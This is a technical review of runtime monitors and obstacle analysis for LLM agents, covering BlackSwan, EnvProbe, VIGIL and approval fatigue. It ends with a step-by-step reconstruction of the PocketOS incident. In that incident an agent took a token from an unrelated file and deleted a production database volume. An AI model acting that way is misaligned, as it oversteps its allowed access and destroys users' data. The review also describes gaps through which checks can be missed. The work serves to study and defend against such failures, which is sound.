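For the first three models in the table, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an unchecked agent, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. If the user's request is ambiguous, the same doubt can recur with each new draft. Oh et al. suggest asking the user when this happens.

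The most common error for every method was omission, where the agent never makes a required change. Checking proposed actions can't directly reveal one that the agent never proposed. So when the agent declares the task finished, BlackSwan uses a different question: which part is not done yet? It rejected that declaration in 20.7% of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9% of those that succeeded. With BlackSwan, agents still missed 16 required changes per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD.

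### Suspicions compared with obstacles

BlackSwan's steps resemble the beginning of an obstacle analysis. The expected effect serves as a small goal, which the model negates before looking for specific conditions that would make the negation true. The five kinds of suspicion work like the checklists from the ambulance study.

Regression, however, yields obstacles that are certain to defeat the goal if the recorded domain properties are true. A suspicion is only a proposal from the model, and nothing guarantees that the list is complete. But the model-based method needs no recorded properties, and it can check whether the suspected condition is true now. An obstacle tree for bill-splitting could include "a guest cancelled", but someone would still have to check last night's messages to see whether a guest had.

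In logic, asking what an action needs and asking what could defeat it amount to the same thing, since one can negate each answer to get the other. For a language model, the wording made a difference. Oh and colleagues varied the question and whether the model had to write its list before testing:

| | List written before testing | No separate list |
|---|---|---|
| "How could this be wrong?" | 81.6% | 72.7% |
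| "What does this require?" | 76.0% | 72.6% |

The direction of the question affected results only when the model committed to a list first. Even the weakest combination did better than ACCORD, which completed 69.3% in this comparison, so the question's direction explains only part of BlackSwan's advantage.

### Obstacles from simulated failures

Each suspicion in BlackSwan applies to one action and lasts only until the task ends. Engineers designing a system need to know about obstacles that apply to many situations. The REAL framework in *From Failure to Alignment* identifies such obstacles for systems that contain machine learning, but it derives them from simulated failures rather than by asking a language model.

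The example is a car that brakes for pedestrians. A neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, and ordinary control software applies the brakes. The goal that the car always detects a pedestrian depends on the domain assumption that pedestrians are visible. REAL tests this in a driving simulator:

1. Engineers write a grammar, a set of rules for combining people, surroundings and behaviour into scenarios.
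2. A search program generates scenarios and favours those in which the car violates a requirement.
3. Engineers discard failures in unrealistic scenarios or in conditions outside the car's intended use.
4. They group the remaining failures and describe each group as an obstacle.

The groups were children, who appear small in the image; pedestrians whose clothing or background makes them hard to pick out; and fog. The system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. The researchers then tried several countermeasures:

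| Countermeasure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detection network | Better average accuracy, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retrain on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the previously failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Retrain on 50 examples of failures | Almost none |
| Brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
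| State limits on visibility and response time | Clarified what the system promises |

The late braking probably had a cause other than the larger network's slower response, which is the paper's explanation. The network took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in that time.

The retraining and cautious braking are standard techniques, and the experiment didn't test them without REAL, so it doesn't measure what the obstacle analysis added. The researchers grouped the failures by hand, and no actual stakeholders took part.

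REAL can reveal an obstacle that nobody suspected, such as a particular combination of clothing and background, but it finds only combinations that the grammar allows. The simple experiments varied people's size, clothing, distance and direction, and the weather, so they could not have revealed a problem with a dog running into the road. For an LLM agent, engineers would need a simulated environment that contains realistic faults, such as an access token that grants more permissions than its name suggests.

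### How good are lists written by a model?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a language model's list of obstacles with one written by experts. The closest measurements are of hidden assumptions, goals and hazards.

Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, used Llama 3.3 70B to find unstated assumptions in single requirements. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, used GPT-4o to extract goals from 34 interviews with software users. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model had the smaller task of deciding which hazards could lead to which losses. This task is part of STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe control actions.

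| Study | Reference list | Items found | Items not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 847 assumptions in 312 requirements, part of them used for the test | 78% | 19% of the model's items |
| Sharfuddin and Breaux | Goals noted by the interviewers | 173 of 249 (69%) | 30 goals |
| STPA framework | Links in the STPA handbook | 100% for a radiation therapy system | Many false links |

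Sharfuddin and Breaux report a match of 62%, apparently because they include the 30 additional goals in the total.

The same model found only 61% of the assumptions with a plain prompt, so the method does help. The figures for assumptions look encouraging, but they depend on a reference list whose origin is unclear. The paper says the annotation was done by hand, yet it also describes a program that sends each requirement to a language model and stores the assumptions it returns. If the list came from that program, the scores measure how well two models agree, and an assumption that both miss would not lower them.

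Most of the paper's examples also concern vague words. One is the assumption that "quickly" means within 200 milliseconds for 1,000 simultaneous users. Asking a customer about this is useful, but the assumption is not about the environment, unlike the one about the shock absorbers at Warsaw.

Expert lists are incomplete too, so an item missing from them may still be right. All but two of GPT-4o's additional goals were ones the interviewers had overlooked in the transcripts. In one of the two errors, the model listed saving and reading posts offline as a goal, when the user had described being offline as an obstacle. In the STPA study, some links that seemed false were also ones the handbook's experts had missed.

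The rule for matching items can change a score as much as the choice of model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared hazard analyses from different models. Agreement rose by 43 to 61 percentage points when items were matched by meaning instead of shared words. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A long list may contain many useless items and still omit an important one.

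*SAFARI* (2026) uses a more suitable test. It evaluates several leading models on hazard analyses from real automotive projects, including the open-ended task of describing hazardous events. A similar test for obstacles would give the model a goal and a description of the domain, then have experts judge the obstacles it lists and identify any it misses. The ambulance study would make a poor test case because descriptions of it are probably in the models' training data.

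### Can a model find what it has overlooked?

With any method that questions a model about its plan, the model may overlook the same conditions it overlooked while planning. In PCE and BlackSwan, the same model makes the plan, generates the doubts about it and evaluates them.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) supports the objection. Four models tried to solve planning problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. They ignored preconditions and failed in most cases. They tended not to inspect the state of the environment before acting, even when they could, and attempted actions that were impossible or potentially dangerous. None of the prompting strategies or agent designs tested solved the problem, and the most expensive cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success.

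*SIMMER* (2026) provides evidence against this objection. It runs cooking plans in a simulated kitchen and looks for mistakes that cause no immediate error. Models often lost track of conditions that earlier steps had changed, but made substantially fewer such mistakes when the prompt told them to reason explicitly about each change. BlackSwan's results are also evidence against the strong form of the objection. All four models completed more tasks when they had to question their own actions, so they must have been able to find some of the errors they would otherwise have made.

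These findings are compatible if models overlook conditions for two reasons. A model may have learned that guests sometimes cancel but fail to use that fact when splitting a bill. A specific question about splitting the bill can then lead the model to identify the condition, while a general instruction to reason carefully may not. Or the model may lack the relevant information, for instance because the condition depends on an undocumented detail of one company's service. A question can't supply that information, but the company's data or documents might.

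None of these experiments measures how many overlooked conditions are of each kind. To find out, researchers could take failed runs, identify the false assumption in each, and ask the model about the plan without showing it the outcome. They could do this once without giving the model access to the environment and once with access. Comparing the results would show how many of the false assumptions the model can identify from the question alone and how many more it finds by inspecting the environment.

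BlackSwan's remaining failures suggest that knowing where to look is only part of the problem. In 11.3% of them, none of the agent's checks read anything from the app where the error was. In the others, the agent read something from the right app, though perhaps not the relevant record.

A stronger model may overlook less. Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the safety of an AI tool and counted how many of 21 safety principles appeared in the result. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18, and a weaker pair covered 12. The principles came from an earlier analysis with the same tool, so this is partly a test of consistency. Most of the other experiments used small or inexpensive models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might be better at planning and finding faults.

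Another response is to rely less on the model to come up with the cases to check. Tetteh and colleagues' program creates an empty entry for every combination of a controller, an action it can take and one of four ways the action could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't accidentally skip a combination. It can still give a wrong answer or omit a controller when it first describes the system.

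*Testing the Planning Claims* recommends a separate program that blocks any action whose preconditions are not met. The program won't overlook a precondition just because the model did, but it can enforce only the preconditions that someone has given it.

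## Checking an agent's assumptions while it works

A program that checks an agent's next action can test a fact about the environment, such as whether a file still exists, or it can test whether the action follows a rule, such as "ask the user before deleting anything". Only a fact check shows whether something the agent relies on is true. BlackSwan, which has a model look for evidence against its own action, tests facts.

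### Choosing which beliefs to check

Checking every belief before every action would leave an agent little time for its task. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) presents EnvProbe, a system that gives an agent a limited number of checks and chooses where to use them.

The agent keeps a table of beliefs, with one row for each fact it tracks, such as whether a tool is available or a door is locked. Before each action, EnvProbe gives every row four scores between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

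- **Importance:** how much the task depends on this fact.
- **Relevance:** how directly the proposed action depends on it.
- **Age:** how long ago the agent last checked it. The score reaches 1 after ten steps.
- **Doubt:** 1 minus the confidence that the model reports.

Suppose an agent is about to use a tool that needs an open connection. With illustrative scores, the row for the connection might total 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.7, and the row for an unrelated tool might total 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.9. EnvProbe picks the connection because its total is the highest. If that total reaches a set threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent reads the actual value from the environment, corrects the row and plans again. Otherwise, the agent carries out the action and updates the table from the result.

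Each check uses one of the steps available for the task, so an agent that checks more has fewer left for the work.

### What EnvProbe gained

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini in three simulated worlds. One contains tools that depend on each other, and the other two are spatial, with objects that move and routes that open and close. The main measure was the share of the table that was correct at the end of a run.

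| World | EnvProbe | Checks at regular intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| Spatial (both worlds) | 34.1% | 30.3% |

Even with EnvProbe, more than half of the agent's beliefs were wrong at the end. It is also unclear whether EnvProbe is better than not checking at all. The paper's abstract reports a substantial improvement over agents that never check, but its tables give only one figure for such agents, 38.7% in the spatial worlds, which is higher than EnvProbe's. This comparison may be unfair, because the same table gives another method two different scores for the spatial worlds, so the rows may cover different runs.

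The result for the tool world is also hard to interpret because the table became 12 points more accurate even though, according to the appendix, none of EnvProbe's checks there corrected a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute the lack of corrections to limitations in the scoring program, but they don't explain the gain in accuracy. In the spatial worlds, 73.5% of the checks corrected a wrong belief, compared with 55.0% when the agent chose rows at random.

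Removing one score at a time gives clearer evidence about which beliefs to check. In the tool world, accuracy fell from 43.1% to 27.1% without the importance score and to 31.0% without the relevance score, but rose to 48.8% without the doubt score. The model's confidence was therefore a poor guide to where its errors were. Song and Cai also prove that a method that checks only what the model doubts misses every error the model is confident about. The flood-sensor engineers faced a similar limit because they recorded claims only for choices they were unsure of.

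But removing doubt also cut the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai take this as evidence that an agent can improve its beliefs in ways that hurt its performance on the task.

EnvProbe relies on its simulated worlds to guarantee that the table already has a row for every fact that matters and that a check always returns the true value. In a real environment, an assumption without a row would never be checked.

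### Checking a command before it runs

A program can work out what to check from the action itself instead of keeping a table. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) does this for terminal commands and edits to program files. Before the action runs, the program compares it with the installed tools or the current file, without calling a language model. This is meant to prevent silent failures, in which an action has the wrong effect but produces no error message.

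Three checks test whether a terminal command is well formed, whether the program it calls is installed, and whether that program's help text lists the options used. Althoubi tried these checks on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Four fifths of the commands were invalid.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Form and installed program | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
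| All three, but letting ambiguous options through | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms came from real options that the program had failed to extract from the help text. Letting ambiguous options through did no apparent harm, but the test could not have revealed any, because none of the invalid commands contained a false option of that kind. The checks typically took less than three milliseconds.

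File edits rely on a different assumption, that the file hasn't changed since the agent read it. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 works only if those lines haven't moved. When Althoubi shifted the contents of files by one line, 99.1% of line-number edits silently corrupted the file. Edits that quote the old text were much safer. When the program required a unique, exact match, it never changed the wrong place and instead reported that it couldn't find the text.

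Exact matching rejects many harmless edits, for example when only the indentation has changed. Althoubi's program, Robust-Apply, allows some differences but refuses to apply an edit when two places match about equally well. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials. On altered files, it applied 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a program that accepts looser matches.

These figures don't show how many real mistakes the checks would catch, because Althoubi created the errors artificially. The only real model output was 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, and all of them were valid.

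Althoubi also acknowledges that the checks cannot determine whether an action is the right one. They show only that the agent can carry it out as written. The command that deleted PocketOS's database would have passed such a check, since Railway's API supported the command and the volume existed.

### From a written rule to a solver query

Companies publish agent "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. Many include rules in ordinary language, but usually nothing enforces them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's actions against such rules, including rules that connect several steps.

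Their main example is an agent that finds moving objects in a car's dashcam video. The camera moves with the car, so the agent first estimates the camera's motion and saves the result, M. It then uses M to align the video frames, and whatever still moves must be a separate object. One rule requires the agent to validate intermediate results such as M before a later step uses them. In the recorded run, no single step looked wrong, but the agent validated only the format of the final output and never checked M.

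VIGIL detects the violation in five steps:

1. **Record the events.** It converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a short record of the output. Event 3 produces M. Event 5, which the agent has proposed but not yet carried out, aligns the frames using M.
2. **Translate the rule.** A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the rule in a small formal language: the agent may align frames using x only after it has validated x. The model may use only actions and arguments that appear in the run. VIGIL reports any rule that it can't express this way.
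3. **Apply the rule to each event.** For event 5, x is M, and the rule becomes the condition below.
4. **Query a solver.** An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. VIGIL gives it the recorded events and the condition. The solver finds a contradiction and identifies event 5 as its source.
5. **Block the action.** The agent can then plan again, or a person can decide what to do.

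The condition for event 5 is:

Align(5, M) ⇒ Validate(1, M) ∨ Validate(2, M) ∨ Validate(3, M) ∨ Validate(4, M)

Here ∨ means "or". The left side is true, and the record contains no validation of M, so everything on the right is false. This reasoning works only if the record is complete. If the agent had validated M inside a script that VIGIL couldn't observe, the solver would still find a contradiction.

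The language model only translates the rule, and the solver checks whether the agent has broken it. VIGIL can check prohibitions and preconditions before an action runs. If a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL has to wait before it can give a verdict, as the three-valued monitors for ambulances do.

### What VIGIL caught and missed

Li and colleagues compared four systems on 152 runs, of which 72 broke a rule.

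| System | What it examines | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | All events so far | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | The whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | The proposed action, against a list of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | The proposed action, when it triggers a rule | 34 | 12 |

The test suits VIGIL. The researchers kept a violation only if they could identify it from the recorded events, which excludes the cases an event monitor is most likely to miss. AgentSpec and Progent examine one action at a time, so the researchers also had to approximate rules about earlier steps for them. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL led the next best system by less than half a point on a combined measure of accuracy.

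In one of the three missed violations, an archiving script deleted the original file without the required integrity check, but the record showed only that the agent had run a script. Some false alarms came from translation errors. The model left out the word "bulk" when it translated a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run. Translating the rules took almost all of that time, but a company could do this once and store the result.

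Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, using harmless substitutes for external tools. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. In one, Databricks, a data company, had instructed agents to stop if its command-line tool was missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent's version check didn't confirm a suitable version, but it continued anyway.

VIGIL and AgentSpec wait until an action would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to intervene earlier. It estimates from past runs how likely an agent is to move from one situation to another, such as from "stove on, agent in the kitchen" to "stove on, agent elsewhere". It steps in when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In driving tests, it gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning of a violation at a setting that produced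 no false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while agents completed about 80% as many tasks as before. Experts still have to define which situations are unsafe.

### Obeying every rule and still failing

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. A rule allows a refund only after the shop has received the returned item. The agent proposes a refund while the order's status is still "not shipped", so the monitor blocks it.

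Now suppose a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, and the status changes to "received". The agent looks up the status, the monitor confirms that the agent has met the condition, and the shop refunds an item that the customer still has. The agent has obeyed every rule, but the domain assumption that "received" means the item is back in the warehouse is false in this case. As with the London ambulance database, looking at the same record again wouldn't help. The agent would need another source, such as a stock count.

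*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar case. A monitor had to stop an agent from sending secrets in an external report, but it received only a label stating whether the report contained a secret. In one run the label was wrong, so the monitor allowed the report. A second monitor, which read the text itself, blocked it. But the second monitor had no information about whether anyone had approved the agent's actions, so neither was enough alone. Each let through two of six unsafe requests, and together they blocked all six. Ferrando constructed these requests to test how the monitors work together, so the result doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

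Conversely, an agent can break a rule without relying on anything false. If it skips the Databricks version check on a computer that has the current version, nothing goes wrong. Blocking the agent is still sensible, because without the check it has no evidence of which version it is using.

### How many conditions can a program check?

Fact checks and rule checks both need conditions that a program can evaluate. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stated what must be true before and after each step of an agent workflow, which is a written sequence of steps. They then used Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs, to find steps whose conditions no earlier step would establish.

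Their 12 workflows, for repairing software and answering questions about AI papers, had 1,460 such conditions, or predicates. Lean or another program could check 1,302 of them (89%), such as whether the agent had written the specified content to the specified file. The other 158 needed a language model's judgement, for example on whether a run contained enough evidence that a software repair was comprehensive.

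The share is probably lower for hidden assumptions. A language model derived the predicates from the written instructions for each step, and the researchers designed them so that a program or a language model could check them. Hidden assumptions are missing from the instructions, and many concern things outside the workflow, such as what an access token permits or where a company stores its backups.

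Even when a program can check a condition, the result may depend on how the run is recorded. Barke and Murali use the rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires a resource and then lets a sub-agent work on it. The run satisfies the rule if the record shows the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but violates it if the record shows that release after the sub-agent finishes.

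### Finding missing preconditions in past runs

All these checks depend on someone supplying the facts to check or the rules to enforce. Barke and Murali propose that programs could find some of the missing ones by "mining" successful and failed runs, documentation and human feedback. If an agent repeatedly double-booked meetings after relying on old information, a program might propose a new precondition that the agent check availability immediately before booking. People would review these candidate rules and facts before adding them to a monitor. The paper is an essay about future research and includes no experiments.

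A program that looks for patterns in past runs can mistake a coincidence for a precondition. If every successful refund happened on a weekday, the program might propose that refunds require a weekday. A reviewer could easily reject this. It is harder to deal with an assumption that was true in every past run and that no event mentions, because nothing in the data distinguishes it. The program that generated obstacles for the ambulance system similarly needed both a failing trace and a successful one.

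For some actions, even one failure does too much harm. Barke and Murali distinguish violations that an agent can still repair from those past a "point of no return". If the agent has relied on old data or is about to skip a confirmation, the monitor can block the next action and have the agent gather the missing evidence. Once the agent has sent an email, disclosed private information or destroyed data, later steps can't undo it, and the remaining options are to stop, alert a person or start again. A monitor for such actions needs the right precondition before the first failure. Simulated runs or other companies' incidents could provide the failed examples, although a simulation would have to include the relevant fault.

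### Between the check and the action

A fact can also change after the agent has checked it. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent checks early in a conversation that a user is free, and schedules a meeting much later. The agent has obeyed the rule "check availability before booking", but someone else may have taken the slot in the meantime. Barke and Murali recommend a fresh check just before the booking. This shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because someone could still take the slot between the check and the booking. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. EnvProbe has the same gap, because a check takes one step and the action can only come in a later one.

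One response is to give each piece of evidence an expiry date. Ferrando's monitor lets an agent that handles computer incidents apply a fix only if someone approved the fix within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint, a state it can return to, within the last three. Ferrando tested 35 combinations of approval and checkpoint ages, and the monitor allowed the fix exactly when both were recent enough.

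The limits of six and three are only examples, and choosing good ones requires knowing how quickly the facts change. The monitor also counts recorded steps, not minutes. If engineers leave some events out of its record to save time, an old approval looks more recent than it is.

Several agents working at once create another gap. Suppose two agents share a budget with $100 left, and each proposes a purchase for $80. If the monitor checks both proposals before either agent pays, both pass, and the agents spend $160. Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every effect that would break a rule under four conditions:

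- Every effect has to pass through the monitor.
- The monitor handles checks and effects one at a time.
- It rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection or a fault in the monitor always stops the action.

The second condition rules out the budget problem. If actions can run in parallel, the monitor needs to check and release each one in a single uninterruptible step, or engineers need a separate argument that the overlap is harmless.

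The proof covers only effects that pass through the monitor, so it doesn't cover a colleague who takes the meeting slot by phone. To close this gap, the service that carries out the action has to check the condition at that moment, for example by refusing to book a slot that is no longer free. Edits that quote the old text work similarly, because the quoted text is what the agent assumes the file contains, and the edit applies only if that text is still there. Another program could still change the file between the match and the write, unless the editing program locks the file first.

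An agent's developers can't add such a test to a service that belongs to another company, but they can ask the agent to check as late as possible. They can also choose services that let them undo a mistake, such as Railway, which now delays deletions for 48 hours.

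## Obstacle analysis of the database deletion, step by step

The PocketOS deletion is a useful test of whether obstacle analysis also works for AI agents, because both companies published accounts and Railway's documentation is public. The analysis below is a reconstruction, made with the knowledge of which conditions mattered. A list written before 24 April 2026 would have included many others that never caused trouble.

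### The goal and five domain properties

The goal is that staging works again and no production data is lost. Nobody had to state the second part, because no developer would accept losing customers' bookings to repair a test environment.

Five domain properties are enough to derive the main obstacles. They describe Railway as it worked in April 2026:

1. Production data is lost if the live copy is gone and nobody can restore a recent one.
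2. Deleting a volume erases its data in every environment that uses it.
3. Deleting a volume also deletes the backups that belong to it.
4. A token works for everything within its scope, whatever its owner created it for.
5. The API carries out a valid delete request at once, and the customer can't undo it.

The second property is partly inferred from Railway's documentation. The third was true from a customer's point of view, although Railway kept other copies elsewhere.

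### Working backwards

The regression works as it did for the ambulance system.

1. **Negate the goal.** At some moment, production data is lost.
2. **Apply property 1.** The live copy is gone, and nobody can restore a recent one.
3. **Apply property 2 to the live copy.** Railway deletes a volume that production uses.
4. **Apply properties 4 and 5 to the deletion.** Someone sends a delete request with a token whose scope covers the volume, and nothing holds the request back.
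5. **Apply property 3 to the backups.** All recent copies belong to the volume, so they go with it.

The result is this tree:

- Production data is lost (both branches must occur)
  - The live copy is gone (all three must occur)
    - The agent asks Railway to delete a volume that production uses, either because the environments share the volume or because the agent has the wrong ID
    - The token is broader than its purpose and covers the volume
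    - No confirmation step or delay stops the request
  - No recent copy is available (both must occur)
    - The recent backups belong to the volume
    - No other recent copy exists

Strictly, only the whole combination is an obstacle, so removing any one condition would have been enough.

The last condition turned out to be false, because Railway had an off-site copy. The stated goal was met in the end, but rental firms spent a Saturday without their bookings. An analyst who had written the goal as "no data is lost" might have accepted a slow off-site backup as a sufficient countermeasure. A better goal would be that production data is never unavailable for more than, say, an hour.

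The first half of the goal has obstacles too. Neither company explains how deleting a volume would have fixed a credential mismatch, so staging might have stayed broken even if the deletion had affected nothing else.

### Where someone could have found each obstacle

| Obstacle | Where to find it | Monitor | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production uses the volume | Only by querying the platform | Before a deletion, list production's volumes and look for this ID | Keep staging in a separate project |
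| Recent backups belong to the volume | Documentation | Check daily that a recent copy exists outside the volume | Export the database to separate storage |
| The token is broader than its purpose | A warning sign in the agent's context; the full scope in Railway's account settings or by testing | Try a harmless request that the token shouldn't allow | Use a narrower token and keep it out of files the agent can read |
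| Nothing stops the request | Documentation | Intercept delete commands before they reach the API | Delay deletions, or have a person confirm them through another channel |

**Backups.** Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane quoted after the incident and called buried. The main page on volumes only links to the backups page, so an agent that read just the main page would have missed the warning. A later Railway guide states more clearly that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. To protect against deletion, it recommends logical dumps, which are exports of a database's contents.

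The agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task, which was reason enough not to use it. But the file may not have shown what the token could do. A monitor could test a token meant only for domains by trying to list volumes with it. If the listing succeeds, the token's scope is too broad. A refusal wouldn't prove that the token can't delete anything.

A narrower token might not have helped either. The single-environment tokens that Abdelwahab lists aren't limited to particular operations, so one used to manage PocketOS's production domains could presumably have deleted its production volumes too. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS couldn't have used it to manage production domains. Crane therefore asks for tokens that customers can restrict by operation.

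**Confirmation.** This obstacle had already caused a loss. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer used the same API command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and deleted the one with the production data. In the forum thread started by antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. An analyst who read the forum that week would have learned of both the missing safeguard and an example of the harm.

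Railway (2026) announced the 48-hour delay for API deletions on 1 May. Railway's command-line tool asks for confirmation before deleting a volume, but an agent can skip this step with an option as easily as a person can. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. The command-line tool already refuses to delete individual files on a volume when an AI agent runs the command.

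### The property someone had to know first

Three of the four obstacles follow from facts that customers could read or test before the incident. The other, that a deletion in staging can reach production, depends on property 2. Without that property, regression leads only to "someone deletes the production volume", which an agent working in staging could dismiss as irrelevant.

Railway's documentation doesn't state property 2 outright. Its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is a volume in a specific environment. The delete command applies to the volume. A third-party copy of the API's definitions, in jason-tan-swe's *Railway GraphQL Collection*, lists an environment ID and a volume ID for each instance. One volume could therefore have instances in both staging and production, and a single command could delete both.

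Other pages suggest the opposite. According to Railway's *Environments*, "All changes made to a service are scoped to a single environment". A volume is not a service, but an agent could easily have taken this sentence as support for its guess. A later guide, Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance*, describes databases and volumes as separate for each environment. The two instances could share a volume ID and still hold separate data, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether they do.

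An analyst who relied on these pages might have recorded "changes in staging never affect production" as a domain property. Regression would then have ruled out the real obstacle, just as a false property about shock absorbers would have ruled out the Warsaw accident. So reading the documentation, which the agent later said it had not done, might not have prevented the deletion.

The query in the table is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how sharing works. If the ID appears among production's volumes, the deletion is dangerous, whether the environments share a volume or the agent picked the wrong one.

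### Two obstacles with one cause

Suppose an analyst who doesn't yet know the platform estimates a 5% chance that staging and production share a volume, and a 40% chance that the only recent backups sit with the volume. Both numbers are invented. If the two conditions are independent, the chance of an unrecoverable loss after a deletion in staging is:

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%

But a single design decision can cause both. If a platform treats the volume as the owner of everything connected with it, one delete command may remove the data in every environment and all the backups. Abdelwahab describes the deletion of the backups as a "cascading delete". On such a platform, the backups are more likely to be deleted if the volume is shared. If that chance rises from 40% to 90% whenever a volume is shared, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. It can't exceed 5%, because two conditions can't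 occur together more often than the rarer one does.

These percentages reflect what the analyst doesn't know, because each condition is either true or false on a given platform. Reading the sentence about backups in Railway's documentation raises the 40% to nearly 100% for a customer with no other copy, and raises the risk to about 5%. A query about the volume then changes the risk to either zero or near certainty. Reading one page and making one query is therefore more useful than refining the estimates.

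### How many alarms are real?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor checks 2,000 of an agent's actions a day, and two of them rely on a false assumption. The monitor detects 90% of such actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest.

- False alarms: 1,998 × 0.01 ≈ 20 a day
- True alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 a day
- Share of alarms that are real: 1.8 / 21.8 ≈ 8%

Checking only irreversible actions changes the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that a Claude model judged 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls to be irreversible. At that rate, 16 of 2,000 actions would be irreversible. The table assumes that both violations are among those 16.

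| What the monitor checks | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 actions | 20 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 16 irreversible actions | 0.14 | 1.8 | 93% |
| 16 irreversible actions, with a 10% false-alarm rate | 1.4 | 1.8 | 56% |

The last row covers the case where harmless deletions look more suspicious than other harmless actions. The narrower monitor also misses any violation that involves a reversible action.

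Someone must still decide which actions are irreversible, and that decision depends on another domain property. A monitor given only the dashboard's 48-hour rule, for example, would have treated the PocketOS command as reversible and not checked it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for "auto mode", a feature of the programming agent Claude Code in which a language model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If two of 2,000 daily actions were violations, these rates would give about eight false alarms and 1.7 true ones a day, so about one alarm in six would be real. A blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so most false alarms don't reach a person.

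Auto mode is meant to block a case much like the start of the PocketOS incident, in which an agent gets a login error and searches files for other tokens. It would block the search because the user hadn't authorised it. Auto mode doesn't process the results of the agent's tool calls, so it couldn't have used them to detect that the volume belonged to production.

### How people respond to approval requests

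If alarms go to a person, their number affects how carefully that person reads them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

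The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. The result still fits other evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions case by case approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case review in the initial sample.

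If reviewers caught real alarms as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, then with 1.8 true alarms a day they would stop about one of the eight violations that occur every four days. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires and shows that sending more actions for review can make the outcome less safe, though this has not been tested with people in that study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only high-impact or uncertain actions.

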